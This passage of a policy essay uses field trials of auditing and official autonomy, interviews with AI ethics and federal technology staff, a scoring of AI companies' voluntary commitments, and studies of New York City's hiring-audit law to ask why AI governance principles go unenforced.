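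People who can appeal an AI-assisted decision have a personal stake in it, as the villagers had in their wages. A firm whose loan the fraud model delays has good reason to contest the delay, but no reason to work out how often the model is wrong. Appeals can therefore correct individual mistakes, but someone must have the duty to check the model as a whole. Without such a check, Australia's welfare department went on averaging incomes while recipients won their cases one at a time.

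### Changing who pays the auditor

The Indonesian auditors worked for the government. In many other fields, including corporate accounting, the audited organization chooses and pays its auditor. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had this arrangement since 1996, when a court ordered the most polluting kinds to submit yearly audits. Each plant hired a certified auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution three times a year and send the results to the regulator.

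Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Auditors would lose money at that price if they took every reading, so some were probably inventing them, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose their certificates for false reports.

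The trial covered all 473 plants in the state's two largest industrial regions that had to be audited by this class of auditor. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement for two years, assigning each plant an auditor at random and paying the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges checked 20 percent of the auditors' readings by taking their own measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

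The table shows how often readings of particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, fell between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit. An auditor who wanted to make a dirty plant look compliant without attracting attention would report a reading in this range.

| Plants | Auditors' readings just inside the limit | Engineers' readings just inside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old arrangement | 73% | 19% |
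| New arrangement | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

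About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement, a modest fall that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from a truthful report because the regulator imposed its harshest penalties on the worst violators. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants that submitted audits. In Indonesia, by contrast, prosecutions were rare.

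The researchers introduced the four changes almost as a single package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus was probably not enough by itself. The researchers estimated that taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, but the gap between the highest and lowest pay was only 17,500 rupees. An auditor who cared only about that year's earnings would still have invented the readings. Honest auditors must also have valued something else, such as keeping their certificates, getting work the following year or doing the job properly.

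The new arrangement did not make more plants take part. About 30 percent of the plants submitted no audit each year, with no significant difference between the two groups. An honest auditor can't report on a plant that submits nothing, just as an auditor who checks the entries in an AI inventory won't find the tools that an agency left out.

### Bonuses and autonomy in Punjab

While the Gujarat trial strengthened checks, a trial in Punjab, Pakistan, partly removed one. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, which involved about 600 officials who buy supplies for government offices in education, health, agriculture and public works. Before paying a vendor, each official had to send the paperwork to the Accountant General, a federal office with a branch in each district. The branch could demand more documents and delay payment.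 The government's stated purpose was value for money, but when the researchers asked officials what would harm their careers, far more considered incomplete documents a severe problem than said the same of paying too much.

The researchers randomly assigned the officials to four groups. The first received more autonomy. Its members got 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash to spend without prior approval, although auditors could still examine the spending at the end of the year. They also got an official checklist that limited which documents the Accountant General could demand. The second group competed for bonuses of up to two months' salary, which a committee awarded for value for money, and three quarters of its members won one. The third group received both the autonomy and the chance to win a bonus, and the fourth received neither.

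The study measured performance by comparing the prices officials paid for the same goods, such as paper and cleaning products, across more than 21,000 purchases. Autonomy lowered prices by 8 to 9 percent without affecting the quality of the goods. With bonuses alone, prices were about 3 percent lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

Both effects depended on the local branch of the Accountant General. Unspent budgets lapse at the end of the fiscal year, so a branch that leaves many approvals until the last month is probably holding officials up.

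| Local branch | Autonomy | Bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Approves promptly through the year | No clear effect | Prices about 6% lower |
| Leaves many approvals to the last month | Prices up to 20% lower | No clear effect |

An official can earn a bonus only by getting a better price. Where a branch delayed payment, vendors charged more for the wait, and the official could do little about it. Autonomy helped there because it removed the delay. This comparison was not planned before the trial began, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. The pattern mostly held under several other measures of how obstructive a branch was, but prompt and slow districts may still differ in unmeasured ways.

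Their model gives the conditions under which removing an approver helps. In the researchers' example, the lowest possible price of an item is 100. A lazy or corrupt official pays 123 without an approver, and a good approver lowers this to 113. But a bad approver raises the price to 135 for a good official and 138 for a bad one. If half of the officials and half of the approvers are bad, the average price is 121.5 with approval and 111.5 without it. With half of the officials still bad, approval lowers the average price only if fewer than one in six approvers is bad. The prices are invented, but an approval step can do harm even when approvers are no worse than the people they supervise, because a bad approver can raise prices more than a good one lowers them.

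The model implies that autonomy and bonuses together should lower prices at least as much as either does alone, but their combined effect fell between their separate effects.

### Managers and projects in Nigeria and Ghana

Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, found a similar pattern in an observational study. They surveyed management practices in the Nigerian civil service and compared them with independent engineers' assessments of how far 4,700 public projects had progressed. Organizations that gave their staff more autonomy completed more of their projects, and those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer.

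The World Bank's *What makes bureaucracies work better*, a blog post on an earlier version of the study, reports that project completion was 14 percent higher where autonomy was one standard deviation greater, and 12 percent lower where management by performance was one standard deviation stronger. Of the projects, 31 percent were fully complete and 38 percent had never started. Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2018), in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, found both associations again in 3,600 projects in Ghana. They attribute part of the problem with incentives to staff having several tasks at once, as the two-task model would predict.

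Causation could also run the other way. A ministry whose projects are failing may attract closer monitoring, and one with a good record may earn more freedom. The Punjab trial makes it more plausible that autonomy improves results, at least for simple purchases. It provides less support for the idea that monitoring makes things worse, because bonuses did no harm there.

These studies also use "monitoring" to mean different things. In Java and Gujarat, outsiders compared what officials or auditors reported with independent inspections of a road or a chimney. In Nigeria, the measure covered how far an organization collected indicators of its own performance, reviewed them and rewarded staff for them. Staff can satisfy such a system by improving the indicators. The two sets of findings may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

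### From roads and chimneys to AI systems

The colleague who reviews the impact assessment of a high-impact system may report to the same chief as the system's developer, and the Phoenix executives controlled even the outside review of their own project. One alternative, based on the Gujarat trial, is for a central fund to pay reviewers from other agencies, assign them at random and have a second team redo a share of their work. When a company pays for a bias audit of its own hiring tool, the conflict of interest is closer to the original one in Gujarat.

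Raising the chance of an audit is not enough without a real penalty and a good test. Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when every road was audited. In Gujarat, checking one reading in five, together with the other changes, removed most of the false reports. The two results are in different units, so they can't be used to rank the reforms, but in Gujarat engineers repeated the measurement itself and auditors risked losing future work. The equivalent check for an AI label would be to watch how analysts use the fraud score.

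Each of the three field trials depended on something that a team could measure independently, such as the depth of gravel, the dust in smoke or the price of paper. Investigators could check the fraud model in a similar way by examining a random sample of the loans it flagged and passed, without seeing its scores. Nobody has an equally direct way to measure whether a system is "respectful of the nation's values", one of the 2020 principles. In Punjab the researchers studied only standard goods because they couldn't compare prices for more varied ones. Their finding that officials buy paper more cheaply when given more autonomy therefore doesn't show that officials would choose better AI systems.

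*Autonomy*, a summary of the Punjab trial on the development economics website VoxDev, recommends giving officials more freedom and auditing them rigorously afterwards. It makes a good case for this where a mistake does little harm and can be found later. An unnecessary hold on a loan may ruin a small firm before any auditor arrives, which is a reason to keep an approval step for high-impact systems and drop it for office tools. Agencies could also check their approvers, as the researchers in Punjab did. A governance board that clears most of its cases in the week before a deadline may be slowing projects without improving them.

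Corruption appears to have been a larger problem in these trials than in the audited American AI programs, where staff mostly lacked time, instructions or a reason to act. It is unclear whether checks that deter theft also reduce neglect. Bandiera and colleagues cite international evidence that laws constraining how officials buy goods work in most low-income countries but do harm in richer ones. If the same is true of AI, wealthy governments should be more cautious about adding approvals than the Indonesian and Indian results alone suggest.

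### A trial of AI labels

OMB could test some of this directly. It could choose 200 systems that agencies had labelled as not high-impact, in areas where OMB presumes AI to be high-impact. It would randomly select half of them and tell the offices that run those systems that a team from outside the agency will visit to see how staff use them. Offices could then correct their labels, and the team would examine all 200 systems. If 40 percent of the labels were wrong in the group without a warning and 20 percent in the group with one, a trial of this size would have an almost 90 percent chance of detecting the difference.

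In Java, Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts rather than single villages, because officials who heard of an audit nearby might behave as if they would be audited too. The proposed design has the same problem, so OMB would probably have to assign visits to whole agencies or bureaus, and would need more systems to get an equally clear answer. The team would also have to search for tools missing from the inventory, because an office that expects a visit can avoid it by not listing the system.

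## Interviews with staff and evidence from companies

A trial can show that changing a rule works, but it seldom shows what obstacles face the people who must carry out the rule. Researchers have asked them, first in technology companies and later in federal agencies. The company evidence also helps to show whether the implementation gap is specific to government, where elections, civil service rules and procurement law could all cause it.

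### Ethics staff without authority

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former members of responsible AI teams at large technology and consulting firms. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. The interviews therefore show what kinds of obstacles exist, but not how common they are.

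The interviewees mostly found their colleagues friendly. Engineers said they wanted to help, but product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders set the launch dates. Ethics staff could recommend a change but had no power to require one. Teams often consulted them only after training a model, when any serious advice meant a delay. Reviews at the design stage went better, because the team could still change direction.

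Companies also judged teams on figures such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff struggled to produce a comparable number. One intern's job was to prove that a platform would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by restricting it, and he did not recall anyone proving it. When ethics staff gave engineers a tool for testing fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80 percent or 85, and often nobody could tell them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model doesn't fully explain this, because the engineers wanted a target. They had none because nobody had decided what "fair" required, which was Mittelstadt's complaint about principles.

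Frequent reorganization was another obstacle. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff without formal power depend on knowing whom to persuade, and they lost some of those contacts in each reorganization. Bowen recommends asking again after a refusal, but that is harder when the person who refused has moved and the successor has never heard of the request.

Staff who objected to a launch did so in their own name. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to become the whistleblower if something went wrong, with no protection. Interviewees said that colleagues from marginalized groups felt this pressure more. Some staff found ways to avoid it. One woman rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and offered to help them make a better product instead. This works when a fairer model also makes a better product, but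 it gives her no argument when fairness and product quality conflict.

### Volunteers and vetoes

The earlier study *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) suggests how responsible AI work began. It draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organizations; 21 of the interviewees were based in the United States. Eleven did this work as volunteers on top of their jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. In several cases a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed. Some volunteers did not know how to describe this work in their performance reviews.

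Most of the organizations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press or the law. Staff learned to use that pressure, for example by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem.

The interviewees wanted tools that test each model and send the results to a company-wide review before release. They also wanted their employers to count effects on society when measuring success. Some thought a misleading metric was more dangerous than no metric. The researchers then presented early findings at a machine learning conference, where workshop participants' recommendations included letting people at several levels veto a project. A veto would give ethics staff the authority they lacked, but the Punjab trial showed that a bad approver can also do harm.

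Both studies are now dated. They describe companies before most of today's AI products and rules existed, and several of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had left their organizations within a year.

### Federal staff who want to move faster

For its April 2026 report, Brookings interviewed 11 current and former employees of eight federal agencies. Many of the federal technologists wanted to get useful AI into service and could not, whereas ethics staff at the companies wanted to slow products down.

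Hiring was one reason. About 1,600 of the more than 56,000 technical jobs that agencies had advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. The annual number reached 318 in 2024, but from the start of 2025 to March 2026 agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that required AI expertise. Interviewees attributed the shortage more to the lack of promotion than to low pay, the usual explanation. Most of the advertised jobs with a known pay grade started at around $100,000 or more. The staff cuts of early 2025 probably made the shortage worse, because agencies had hired many of their AI specialists within the previous year and can dismiss recent hires more easily.

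Money and purchasing rules were further obstacles. Agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the year it covers, and AI can change a lot in that time. A central modernization fund is more flexible, but its applications are long and agencies are generally expected to repay the money. Where agencies named a developer, contractors had helped build 72 percent of the AI in full use, so most projects also have to go through procurement.

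Some of these rules even obstruct the safeguards. OMB's minimum practices for agencies include seeking feedback from users and the public. But agencies need OMB's approval for some surveys under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a law meant to reduce the burden of government forms, and approval can take six to nine months.

Interviewees also described a risk-averse culture. Those who had successfully expanded a pilot often credited a supervisor who had explicitly allowed them to experiment, and White House directives under both presidents had protected them from criticism. Nearly 60 percent of the AI uses whose stage was known were still pilots or not yet in service. Brookings takes this as a sign of growth, but it could also mean that many pilots stall.

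Excessive caution also harms people, although the harm is harder to see. Suppose the loan office's analysts would catch 200 frauds a month unaided and 300 with the new model. Then another 100 frauds get through each month that the agency spends approving the model. This supports faster approval but not less monitoring, because a year later the same model caught only 100 frauds a month.

Federal security rules focus on the period before launch, when officials assess a system once and authorize it, but monitoring must continue afterwards. This may explain how agencies can be too cautious and still neglect safeguards. For example, an agency can take a year to approve a useful tool and then never check whether it still works.

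### Human review after the staff cuts

Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026, still wanted safeguards. According to Will, he would let AI agents work unsupervised only if they had minimal access, ran on well-analyzed networks with a protected zone, and were continuously monitored. He also wanted more regulation of AI companies. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping people in the loop and compared deploying AI to handing a gun to a child.

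Rojas's safeguards would limit the damage an agent could do to the department's computers. They wouldn't help the 400 honest firms that the fraud model delays each month, because the model harms them without exceeding its authorized access. Rojas was speaking about AI in general, but OMB's rules still require human oversight for high-impact AI, so an agency without enough reviewers is supposed to stop using the system.

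### When staff say they have no time

Interviewees in both companies and agencies blamed a lack of time or people, but their statements are hard to interpret. One former ethics worker recalled product teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

When staff tell interviewers that they had "no time" for a fairness test, the cause may be a real shortage of time or the company's incentives. Suppose a team of five has ten weeks, or 2,000 working hours, before a launch. A 60-hour test would take each person a day and a half, so "no time" would mean that the company's incentives favor launching on time over running the test, even when the delay is that short. If the team first had to label new data and the whole job took 600 hours, the delay would be three weeks and a shortage of time would be more believable.

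How a unit used its resources is better evidence of a shortage than its own explanation. The IRS's claim of a shortage is more credible than the Pentagon's, because the IRS stopped its quality reviews after losing most of its oversight team, while the Pentagon left approved posts empty as it expanded its use of AI.

Interviewees also tend to blame whatever gets in the way of their own work. Ethics staff blamed launch dates, and federal technologists blamed procurement. Ali and colleagues interviewed only four people who worked in machine learning but not on ethics. One of them, a director, said he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that his company was well managed, though academics had repeatedly criticized it for racial bias in its algorithms. A study that had interviewed only directors would have found hardly any gap between principles and practice, though this director's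 confidence doesn't prove that the ethics staff were right.

### Sixteen companies and their promises

Published documents offer a partial check on these accounts. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

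The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The results for individual questions show more about where companies made an effort.

| What a company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
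| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety team resources or authority | 2 |
| It has a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| It supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company took the steps that help sell a model or that require only joining a group. Only Google and Inflection could show that they gave a safety team real support, which fits what ethics staff told interviewers.

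A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish anything, and some have good reason to keep security measures secret. This caveat matters most for the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Eleven companies scored zero on this. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only 17 percent fits the individual scores, since three companies earned two of the three points and two earned one, for a total of 8 out of 48.

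Other features of the scoring also make the companies look better than they are. A company without image or audio models automatically earned all four points for marking AI-generated content, as many as Apple earned in total. The researchers also gave credit for one good step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse.

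Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the scores can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent, but companies that already did what the commitments ask were probably the most ready to sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as fulfilling them and that companies report after six months on what they did.

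### A law that employers can decide doesn't apply

New York City went further than voluntary promises. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify applicants. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it passes 50 of every 100 men but 35 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

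For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for these documents in late 2023, about four months after the law took effect. They searched as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or restaurants.

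The other 95 percent of employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one needs an audit. An employer with no audit online may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is not covered, or may not know about the law. It may also still be looking for an auditor or have an audit it has not published. A missing notice may have been emailed to applicants, and some documents were hard to find. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. When they and Consumer Reports contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

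Employers with bad audit results have a reason not to publish them. Of 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that, and that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then not posted it. A published ratio of 0.7 could help rejected applicants sue. The researchers estimated the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year. If the chance of enforcement were 5 percent, the expected fine would be about $27,000, which many large employers would prefer to a discrimination lawsuit.

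More audits appeared later, but not many. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 in total.

### Nobody calls the hotline

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and relied mainly on complaints. Few applicants could have complained, because they rarely know that software scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 audit in which the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called the enforcement "ineffective". The complaint system also failed. When auditors telephoned the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department.

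The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department knew it lacked technical expertise and still did not consistently ask that office for help. Because help was available inside the same city government, the problem may not have been only a shortage of capacity. Both reviews covered only companies that had posted something, so neither could find an employer that wrongly decided it was exempt.

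The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), it also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former senior federal consumer protection official. It has more money and staff and a focus on algorithmic decisions. The law's definition of a covered tool hasn't become stricter. If many more employers now post audits, weak enforcement was probably holding compliance down. If they mostly still say the law doesn't apply, the definition is the larger problem.

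### Whether government is different

Employers in New York can decide that a hiring tool does not carry the most weight in a decision, and federal officials can similarly decide that an AI system is not the "principal basis" for one. Brookings found two Justice Department entries for what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. One office had labeled it high-impact and another had not.

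New York City also asks more of private employers than of its own agencies. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the comptroller's 2023 recommendations on its own use of AI. It had started a risk assessment process, but the process was consultative or voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. A new office for algorithmic accountability was due by June. In August, city officials said only that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions.

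Companies have much the same gap between principles and practice, so elections and civil service rules can't be its main cause. Government does seem to make different mistakes. The companies in the interviews tended to launch too soon, while agencies often launch late. But neither gave enough authority to the people who were supposed to check the result.

This evidence can't show whether agencies follow their principles better than companies do, as we would expect if a duty to serve the public matters most. Researchers could use the hiring law to test this, because it covers city agencies as well as private employers. They would need to find out which tools each employer uses and how much weight it gives them, and then compare the share of covered agencies and covered companies that had posted an audit.
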